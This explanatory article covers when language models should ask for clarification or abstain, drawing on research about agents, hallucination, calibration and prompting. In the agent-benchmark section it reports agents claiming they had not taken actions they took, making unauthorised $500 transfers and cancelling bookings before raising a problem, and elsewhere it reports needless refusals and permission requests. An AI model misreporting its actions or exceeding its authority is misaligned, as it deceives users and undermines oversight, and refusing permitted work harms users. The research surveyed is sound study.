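1. Ask the model several times to list every plausible answer to the question, and merge answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each answer $y$, have the model rewrite the question so that $y$ would be the only correct answer.
3. Ask the model the rewritten question $R$ times, and calculate the share of replies $z_1, \dots, z_R$ that return to $y$:

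$$\hat q_y = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\{z_r = y\}.$$

4. Keep $y$ if it is the single most common reply and $\hat q_y$ reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose a model lists Holloway, Johansson and Phil Harris, who voiced the bear in the 1967 film. It rewrites the question for each name and answers each rewrite ten times. The rewrite for Holloway specifies the 1967 film, and the model answers "Holloway" nine times. The rewrite for Johansson specifies the 2016 film, and the model answers "Johansson" every time. The rewrite for Harris can only specify the 1967 film again, and the model answers "Holloway", so it drops Harris. Two answers remain, so the model should find out which film the user means. If one remained, it could answer, and if none did, it should abstain.

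Tang and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA and on ambiguous database requests. It recovered the set of available answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. They also found that larger models could give more of the valid answers, so a capable model has more reason than a weak one to ask for clarification of the same question.

The method checks only whether the model's answers are stable, so a false answer will pass if the model gives it every time. Even when only one answer survives, answering directly can be a mistake. The model's training might have covered both films but the cast of only one, and a user who wanted the other would get the wrong name. It would be safer to say which film the answer is for. The method also uses 38 calls for one question with five lists, three candidate answers and ten repetitions, which makes sense only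 when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

### Agents that act on vague instructions

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can do more damage with a wrong guess than a model that only replies. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks written for simulated software. One task in each pair was complete, and the agent was supposed to carry it out. The other differed by a single change that gave the agent a reason to refuse or ask for clarification.

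An agent scored a point only if it handled both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always stops would therefore score zero. If an agent ignores the task and stops at random with probability $q$, it gets both right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%.

Two of the eight categories cover the kinds of ambiguity discussed here. In one, the request leaves out a detail the agent needs. In the other, it is unclear what action the user wants. The table gives the percentage of pairs agents got right.

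| Model | Missing detail | Unclear action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 19.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 51.0 | 38.9 |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each agent tried each task once, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 to 18 points. The models could easily rank differently within a category on a new set of tasks. The averages are more reliable, and they suggest that agents find it harder to notice an unclear action than a missing detail. That makes sense, because an agent can easily see when a tool's required date is missing, but an instruction such as "sort out the old accounts" has no obvious omission.

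When the action was unclear, agents failed mostly by going ahead anyway. On average, they carried out the clear versions of tasks 37 points more often than they stopped on the unclear ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got nearly all the clear versions right but stopped on only about a third of the unclear versions of those tasks.

Agents also stopped when they didn't need to. They passed 80.6% of the complete tasks across all eight categories. When an agent failed a task that changes something, it may have asked a needless question or tried and failed. Failures on tasks that only ask for information are easier to interpret, because a judge model decides only whether the reply does what the user asked or declines to. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that agents failed about 15% of the complete versions of these tasks, so needless questions and refusals were probably fairly common.

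Models differed a lot in which mistake they made. Gemini 3 Flash passed 91.7% of the tasks it should have carried out and 43.6% of those it should have stopped on, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus was the only model that did better on the tasks it should have stopped on than on those it should have carried out. Which mistake is worse depends on what the agent is used for. A developer might accept needless questions from an agent that pays invoices, but not from one that looks up opening hours.

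The agents took little account of the harm a wrong guess could do. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. If they had weighed that harm, they should have stopped more often in the first group.

Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. In one task, the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other, and seven models cancelled the existing booking before pointing this out. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took the action and then claimed that it hadn't. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but also didn't refuse or ask, so the user wouldn't have known what was wrong. A developer should therefore check the record of tool calls as well as the final message.

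The benchmark counts a refusal and a clarifying question as equally correct, although a question is usually more useful when the user only left out a date. It also can't show whether the agent would have used the user's reply well.

### How training may discourage questions

Su and Cardie argue that models answer ambiguous questions directly because training rewards replies that people rate as helpful. Their experiments don't test this, but a small calculation shows how training could have this effect.

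Suppose 60% of people who send a certain request mean one thing and 40% mean another. A rater gives a reply 1 point if it fits the intended meaning, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.3 if it is a clarifying question, which is reasonable but doesn't answer the request. Always guessing the likelier meaning earns 0.6 points on average, so training favours guessing. If the rater scored the whole conversation instead, a question followed by the right answer might earn 0.9, and training would favour asking.

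Some researchers have changed the reward in this way. Tang and colleagues cite work by Zhang, Knox and Choi, who simulated the next turns of a conversation and used them to train models to decide when to ask. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* showed that a suitable reward can make models less hasty, though this doesn't prove that ordinary training made them hasty.

The agent tests also suggest that knowing when to ask depends on more than ability. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at carrying out tasks but worse at stopping. If knowing when to ask came with greater ability, all four families should have improved at stopping.

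### Telling a model when to ask

A developer usually knows which ambiguities matter in their product. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 recommends telling the model when to ask about an important ambiguity. A travel company could tell its assistant to ask which airport the customer wants if the city has more than one, but to assume one adult unless the customer says otherwise. This is more useful than telling the model to ask whenever a request is unclear, because the models in Su and Cardie's study were poor at judging when a request was unclear.

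When the developer can't predict the ambiguities, the prompt can describe how much one must matter before the model asks about it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has a sample prompt that tells the model to make routine decisions itself and check with the user only if different readings would lead to materially different work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* has a sample that tells the model to point out the ambiguity, then either ask one to three precise questions or give two or three plausible readings. For a factual question, giving the readings is often easier for the user, as it was with the snake.

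The prompt can also set what the model does by default when a request is unclear. Anthropic offers two opposite sample prompts. One tells Claude to infer the most useful action and proceed, using its tools to find missing details. The other tells it to give information and recommendations until the user clearly asks for a change. The choice matters even for ordinary requests, because a user who asks if Claude can suggest some changes to code may get only suggestions when they wanted Claude to make the changes.

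#### Actions that need approval

If a developer lists the actions that need approval, the model doesn't have to notice an ambiguity before it asks. An assistant that must always ask before deleting a file will ask about the desktop even if it detects no ambiguity in "clean up". In terms of the rule for asking, the developer has identified the actions where $L$ is large and decided in advance that a question is worth the interruption.

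Under OpenAI's sample policy for GPT-5.6, the model should report its findings without changing anything if the user wants an explanation, a review or a plan. If the user asks for a change, the model can make it locally and run harmless checks without asking. It needs confirmation before a purchase, a destructive action, a change to an outside system or a large expansion of the task. Anthropic's similar list for Claude Opus 4.6 covers actions that destroy data, are hard to reverse or are visible to other people, such as sending messages.

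Repeating these rules can backfire. OpenAI warns that saying "ask first" or "wait for approval" several times can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions that the user already expects. It recommends stating each rule once and naming the safe actions too. A policy for the desktop assistant might be:

> Sort, rename and move files without asking. Ask before you permanently delete a file or send one to anyone. If a request has two likely meanings and you can easily undo your choice, pick the likelier one, say which you picked, and carry on.

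A written policy is still only text in the context. Anthropic says its sample payment rules guide Claude but don't enforce anything, and recommends that a person approve each use of a tool that can move money. In the agent tests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after writing that the tool for checking them was missing. Software that holds every transfer for approval would have prevented this without relying on the models' understanding.

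#### Too many questions

Newer models can also interrupt too often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes asks permission for work that the user has already requested. OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest telling the model to make reasonable assumptions, state them and continue, and to stop only for a few reasons, such as a destructive action or a decision that belongs to the user. To reduce clarifying questions, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends more reasoning effort and a prompt that encourages persistence.

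These prompts can also suppress useful questions. Anthropic's sample prompt for long tasks begins by telling Claude that the user isn't watching and can't answer. Anthropic says this sentence accounts for much of the prompt's effect, and warns that the prompt can make Claude less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. A developer who copies it into a product where the user is watching wrongly tells the model that its questions will go unanswered.

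A model may be able to get clarification without stopping work. OpenAI describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 send the user a question and carry on with the parts that don't depend on the reply. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has a simpler version, in which the model finishes everything it can and puts the question at the end.

The companies' general guidelines for their models take a similar approach. OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user intends, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Claude's constitution says Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, Anthropic encourages Claude to avoid time-consuming waits, for example by making its choices clear and reversible. Neither company sets a numerical threshold for asking, so the developer or the model still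 has to judge when a question is worthwhile.

#### Wrappers that ask first

A developer can put the model inside a wrapper, which is a prompt or program that makes it gather certain information before it answers. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical assistant that must find out a patient's history, medications and allergies before it makes a recommendation. Without the wrapper, the same model might answer without gathering this information first.

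The researchers compared four versions of an assistant: a plain chatbot, one that asked for clarification first, one that proposed a plan and waited for confirmation, and one that helped the user check its answers. People who didn't know which version they were reading scored 180 transcripts from three models. The main result is that the version designed to help with checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for such help from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 with all four versions. Llama 4 Scout did best on this measure as a plain chatbot. These results are a good reason not to assume that a version developed for one model will work on another, though they aren't evidence that telling an assistant to ask first produces better questions.

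Some indirect evidence also suggests that an instruction about ambiguity can fail completely. Su and Cardie report the models' accuracy with a setting labelled "refuse if ambiguous". When asked to judge the ambiguous questions, GPT-4o had called 80.3% of them ambiguous. If it had refused those, it could have got at most about 20% of the ambiguous questions right, but it got 53.6% right, almost the same as without the setting. None of the six OpenAI models lost more than 3.3 points of accuracy. If the setting did what its name suggests, these models mostly did not follow it.

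A wrapper that works may still not be worthwhile if it asks a question every time. Suppose 10% of requests are ambiguous and the model would guess wrong on 40% of those. Without questions, only 4% of all requests would go wrong, so asking every time is worthwhile only if a wrong guess is more than 25 times as bad as having to answer a question. Medical advice could meet that standard, since a missed allergy can be very serious, but a search assistant probably wouldn't.

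A developer can test a wrapper or a new instruction using the paired design from the agent tests. They write two versions of each of 50 typical requests, one complete and one missing something important, then count how often the model asks for clarification on each kind. If it asks on 80% of the incomplete requests and 10% of the complete ones, the instruction is working well. If it asks on 80% of both, the instruction has only made the model ask more often, whether or not anything is missing.

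### Requirements nobody writes down

A prompt can leave out requirements without seeming ambiguous. A person who asks for a product description may not mention that it should be truthful about the size, or that it shouldn't insult a competitor. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines requirements that developers leave out of their prompts. Models met 41.1% of them anyway. But after a change of model or wording, unstated requirements were about twice as likely as stated ones to stop being met, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

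A prompt can therefore seem complete because the current model happens to guess well. The problem appears when the developer switches to a new model and its descriptions leave out the dimensions. Comparing the new output with the prompt won't catch the omission, since the prompt never mentioned dimensions, but a separate list of checks for the output would.

Writing every requirement into the prompt isn't a full solution either. Yang and colleagues found that adding requirements didn't reliably improve results, partly because models struggle to follow many instructions at once. It makes more sense to test for every requirement and include in the prompt only those the model doesn't meet without being told.

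A user may not know what they want until they see it. In its field guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user about anything ambiguous, one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the overall design. For matters of taste, it also suggests asking for several very different mock-ups before any real work begins. People often find it easier to reject a layout than to describe the one they want.

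Some gaps appear only after work begins. The guide recommends having Claude choose the conservative option when it has to depart from the plan, record the decision in a file and keep going. The user can then review a short list of guesses instead of searching for them in the finished work. Anthropic gives no measurements for any of these methods, but a mock-up or an interview takes little time compared with redoing a long task.

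## When the question or its form is unfamiliar

When a model lacks a fact, such as the year a village post office closed, it has to look the fact up, say that it doesn't know, or guess. Asking the user a clarifying question doesn't help. Models often guess, and a false guess presented as fact is called a hallucination. An unfamiliar form, such as text rearranged into a grid, can also cause failures.

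### Familiar names and missing facts

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs inside small Gemma and Llama models that a name is familiar. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden state into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

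Some directions in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same directions distinguished known from unknown for all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, the film *12 Angry Men* activated a "known" direction, while the invented title *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an "unknown" one.

These directions affect whether the model answers. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the hidden state, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were a strong intervention, about twice as long as the hidden state. The effects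 were weaker in the larger models.

The researchers found the directions in the base model, before it had any training in declining questions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have used a distinction the model already had.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar account in 2025. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default and that signals for a familiar name switch this default off, as *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) recounts. The model can then make an error when it recognises the name but lacks the fact. For example, when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't co-author. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

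A tester who asks only about invented people may therefore get a misleadingly good result. Asking for an obscure fact about someone famous is a harder test.

### Weak signals

A model can also answer when its internal state contains signs that it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured a model's leaning just before it produced its first token. They compared the most probable token that would begin an answer with the most probable one that would begin a reply such as "I don't know":

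$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

Here $z$ is a token's logit, the raw score from which the software calculates its probability. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a $\Delta$ of 3.25, so the answering token was about 26 times ($e^{3.25}$) as probable as the abstaining one.

The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information. In a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, $\Delta$ would be higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But $\Delta$ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which means the models leaned towards answering that 27%.

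Typically, about 5% of each network's components had the most to do with this decision. Components in earlier layers made an answer more likely, and those in later layers made it less likely, but often by too little. A small classifier given the activity of these components was correct 12.2 points more often than the sign of $\Delta$. The network therefore held information about answerability that had little effect on its output.

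A stronger signal may not solve the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that favoured abstaining, even by a factor of 1,000, the number of unsupported answers hardly changed. The test questions may also have been easier to recognise as unanswerable than questions that expose ordinary gaps in knowledge. A question about the distant future looks unanswerable, but a question about an obscure post office looks much like one about a famous building.

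### Different reasons to decline

A model might decline because a question is ambiguous, it doesn't know the answer or the request is harmful. Itai and colleagues tested whether these kinds of abstention share an internal direction. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether there was a reason to decline, such as asking who wrote a real novel and who wrote an invented one. They calculated a direction for each reason from 64 pairs, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state of Qwen3 4B.

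Each direction changed how often the model declined for the corresponding reason. For example, when the researchers added the ambiguity direction, the model asked the user which bill a question referred to instead of guessing. One side effect was that subtracting the direction for harmful requests led the model to invent an actress for a fictional film role, after it had previously been unsure. Changing the ambiguity direction, however, had little effect on refusals of harmful requests.

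The directions had cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The overlap is small but probably real, because two random directions in a space with 2,560 dimensions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The results cover only two small models, and they may not apply to gaps in a model's knowledge of real things, because the questions beyond the model's knowledge were about fictional ones. They are still a reason to check whether a model invents more answers after being trained to refuse less.

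### How models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that some guessing begins when a base model learns to predict text. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and labels each statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this labels many statements wrongly, the model will also tend to produce false ones:

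$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{label}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The left side is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{label}}$ is the share of statements it labels wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could plausibly make, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is 1/364. If the model labels 15% of the statements wrongly and $\delta$ is zero, at least 29.7% of its outputs will be errors.

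Facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially difficult because a model can't work out one from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use the number of facts that appear once to estimate how many are missing from the data.

Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product despite this result. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, although it would predict text very badly. The result explains why a base model guesses, and later training can teach it to decline to answer.

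Fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess. Kang and colleagues reported in 2024 that unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data shape the guesses a model makes afterwards. Suppose contractors write example answers that give the closing dates of 500 obscure post offices. If the base model never learned the dates, these answers mostly teach it to respond to such questions by confidently naming a year. Answers that said "I don't know" would teach it to decline. Kalai and colleagues cite a related finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later.

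### Scores that reward guessing

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can reliably answer the same 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four right and scores 64, even though it gave 36 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

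They propose stating a confidence threshold, $t$, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows the expected score from answering at two levels of confidence.

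| Threshold | Loss for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the model should abstain at 60% confidence and answer at 80%. (The paper states the loss at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the two models took the 100-question test under this rule, the cautious one would still score 60, while the one that guessed would score 64 − (36 × 3) = −44.

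One objection is that the argument shows how to maximise a test score, but companies don't have to train their models with the scoring rules of public tests. They could penalise false answers in their own training. The argument is strongest where training itself rewards only right answers, as in the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The rule also doesn't prevent errors the model is sure about. If a model is 95% confident in a false date, it will give that date at every threshold in the table. Many replies also don't fit the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a biography may contain several errors of different importance, and that a model can express uncertainty by hedging or leaving out a detail. They also point out that a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a search may find nothing.

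### Asking for caution in the prompt

Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt will work only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and act on that estimate. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it. They also tried a simpler instruction, asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

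A developer can test a threshold by asking the same questions with a different value in the prompt each time. The table shows invented results for two models on 100 questions.

| Threshold in the prompt | Model A: right / answered | Model B: right / answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| 0.5 | 54 / 70 | 59 / 97 |
| 0.75 | 43 / 50 | 58 / 95 |
| 0.9 | 24 / 25 | 57 / 94 |

Model A follows the instruction. As the threshold rises, it answers fewer questions, and its accuracy on them goes from 60% to 96%. Model B barely changes its behavior. A third model might answer 25 questions at the highest threshold but still get only 15 of them right. The prompt would then have made it answer less often without making it better at choosing which questions to answer.

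An example of declining a question may work better than a rule. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) put five solved examples in the prompt, one of which showed the model declining an unanswerable question and explaining what was missing. With these examples, Qwen2.5 3B declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. The 32B version rose from 56.9% to 66.2%, but the 7B version didn't improve. The 3B model also declined more of the questions it should have answered, up from 18.8% to 23.2%.

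Part of the large gain may come from showing the model the required form of reply. On another test with different questions, Qwen2.5 3B already declined 82.3% of the unanswerable ones without any examples.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded in 2025 that even reasoning models fail to notice when they can't answer a question. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, combines 20 datasets to test this ability. Some of the questions lack necessary details, some rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer.

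In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with instruction-tuned versions that had no reasoning training. They tested the models on questions from AbstentionBench and on school maths problems with one necessary number removed. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

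Every reasoning model was still worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining overall, mainly because of four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. But the gap between answering and abstaining is an imperfect measure of how that training affects abstention, because the gap also widens if the training improves performance on answerable questions. The two models in a pair may also differ in ways other than reasoning training.

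The models' reasoning suggests that they often detected the problem. On unanswerable questions, they usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning anyway. In a smaller experiment, people took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

### Training a model to abstain

Several groups have changed the reward so that models can score well by abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised models for continuing to reason after they had decided whether something was missing. In models with 4 and 8 billion weights, this improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

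Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. For an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for replying "I don't know" and 1 point if it also correctly explained what was missing. For an answerable question, it earned 1 point for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". They also trained versions that left out parts of this method. The table gives results as percentages.

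| Model | Right on answerable questions | "I don't know" on answerable questions | "I don't know" on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Full method (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| No penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 |

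The version trained without unanswerable questions got more answerable questions right than any other version, but it almost stopped saying "I don't know". Someone judging by accuracy alone would choose it, which supports the incentive argument of Kalai and colleagues. Removing the penalty for unnecessary abstention had the opposite effect, and the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

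The full method did less well on unfamiliar tests. On one not used in training, it increased how often the model declined unanswerable questions only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

The reward also doesn't train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. If the question has an answer, a wrong guess carries no penalty, while "I don't know" loses a point. The method trains a model to detect that a maths problem lacks a number, but it would still favour a guess about the post office's closing date. Discouraging that guess requires a penalty for wrong answers, as in the threshold rule.

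### Stated confidence

Users can also ask a model how confident it is. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right, and that human raters often prefer confident answers. Training that rewards what raters prefer can therefore reward confidence that the model's accuracy doesn't justify. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala blames training that treats "I don't know" as no better than an error.

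Even a yes-or-no question about confidence can get a misleading reply. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various people, films and other things. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although it had internal directions that distinguished them from known ones. In a slightly different Gemma model, one direction for uncertainty had a higher value for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time. It therefore predicted errors far better than chance, but not well enough to decide which individual answers to trust.

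Training can reward honest confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correctness with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, a simple form of the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If it states 60%, the average is 0.36, the highest it can get with that answer.

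The average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence accurately. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right, reported honestly, earns $p^2$ on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns nothing. As with any training, the calibration may not carry over to new kinds of question.

Users who can't retrain a model can check its calibration on questions with known answers. If the model states 90% confidence in 100 answers and only 70 are right, users should trust its "90%" much less. Asking the same question several times can also expose a guess, as it did with the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave, but a consistent answer can still be false.

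### Commands that remove hedging

The wording of a request can change how sure a model sounds without changing what it knows. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 factual questions and 50 opinion questions. Each model answered every question three times, once with the question alone, once with an invitation to add caveats, and once with a demand for a straight answer without qualifiers. GPT-4o-mini rated the hedging in the 900 responses from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

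| Wording | Matters of opinion | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to add caveats | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Question alone | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Demand for a straight answer | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The change from 1.59 to 0.43 is the fairest measure of the demand's effect, because the first wording asked for caveats. Much of the result comes from the models following an instruction, since the demand ruled out "maybes". In one response, Claude said that eating meat is unethical, then criticised its own answer as misleading because it left out the qualifications.

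The factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, were too easy to show what happens when a model is unsure, and the experiment didn't measure accuracy. The likely danger is that a model told to answer directly will leave out the warning that its answer is a guess. A user who wants a short reply could ask for the best answer first, then one sentence on its main uncertainty.

### Rearranged text

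A model may have the skills to solve a problem but have trouble reading it. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably because it spells the word out first.

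In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly by disguising AIME problems in 13 ways. Some versions reversed the letters of each word, and others mixed two problems together or arranged the text in a grid. In almost every case, the prompt explained how to recover the original, and a person could do it with pen and paper.

Two of the grids use a "snake" pattern. With dots for the spaces, "ADD 12 TO 30" looks like this:

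```
Horizontal    Vertical
ADD.          A2.0
T.21          D1T3
O.30          D.O.
```

The horizontal version runs left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on, which keeps pieces such as "ADD" and "30" intact. The vertical version goes down the first column and up the second, which separates almost all the letters that were next to each other.

On AIME 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal version and 65% with the vertical one. Qwen3 30B scored 16% and about 1%. Across all 13 changes, the average drop in accuracy was 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini and 47% for Qwen3. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around its rules, though they didn't test this.

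### Reading, reasoning or willingness

A low score on a disguised problem could mean that the model couldn't recover the text, couldn't solve the problem or wouldn't try. These checks help to separate the causes:

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read the failed replies | The model declined | Willingness |
| Ask only for the original text | The text is wrong | Reading |
| Give the original text in a new conversation | The answer is wrong | Reasoning |
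| Do both checks separately | Both succeed, but the combined task fails | Too much work in one reply |

The problems were the same, so a lack of mathematical ability can't explain Gemini's drop from 99% to 65%. The vertical layout probably made the problems harder to read. But Golikov and colleagues also counted a reply as wrong if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, so in some cases Gemini may have worked out what the problem said but reached the limit before solving it. A test with a higher limit would help show how often this happened.

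Qwen3 and the other open-weight models had more trouble with reading. Qwen3 wrote an average of 13,000 tokens per problem on the vertical grid and solved almost none. A 7-billion-weight Nemotron model averaged 27,000 tokens on text that ran around the edge of a rectangle and solved none, so the token limit may partly explain its score.

Deciphering the text can also interfere with solving the problem. In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary maths problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on that problem than when they got it alone. While working on it, the models examined gave 10 to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. The researchers think leftover work from those problems causes the errors, but the attention figures alone can't prove it. Whatever the cause, solving the deciphered problem in a new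 conversation avoids the difficulty.

Claude's refusals are almost no evidence of whether it could read the grids or solve the problems. A tester could explain the purpose of the puzzle, or recover the text with a short program and send Claude the ordinary version. If Claude then solved the problem, the low score would have come from the layout and Claude's reaction to it.

The same approach works for less artificial text. Text copied from a two-column PDF can alternate between the columns line by line, much like the test's mixed-up problems. If a model answers a question about such a page badly, the user can ask it to copy out one column. If the copy jumps between columns, fixing the text will help more than rewording the question.

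## Why a simple text box hides complex control

Much of what a model reads never appears on the user's screen. Suppose a customer types "Can I still return it?" into a shop's chatbot. The message is about six tokens long, but the context may hold 3,000 tokens when the model starts its reply. The table uses invented details to show what else affects the answer.

| What acts on the reply | In this case | Possible effect |
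|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model to suggest an exchange before a refund | The customer never hears about refunds |
| Memory (notes the software keeps from earlier conversations) | The customer bought a tent in October and likes short replies | The model takes "it" to mean the tent and leaves out the exceptions |
| Retrieved text | A search fetches last year's returns policy | The model gives the wrong deadline |
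| Tool descriptions | The order-lookup tool is only for customers who give an order number | The model guesses the purchase date |
| Choice of model | The software sends short messages to a cheaper model | That model overlooks the rule for sale items |
| Reasoning effort | Low | The model doesn't check its dates |
| Random sampling | Two replies are about equally likely | Another customer gets a different answer to the same words |

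The system prompt, memory, retrieved text and tool descriptions all add text to the context. The choice of model and the effort and sampling settings change how the software turns that text into a reply. If a customer gets the wrong deadline because the search found an old policy, rewording the question won't fix it.

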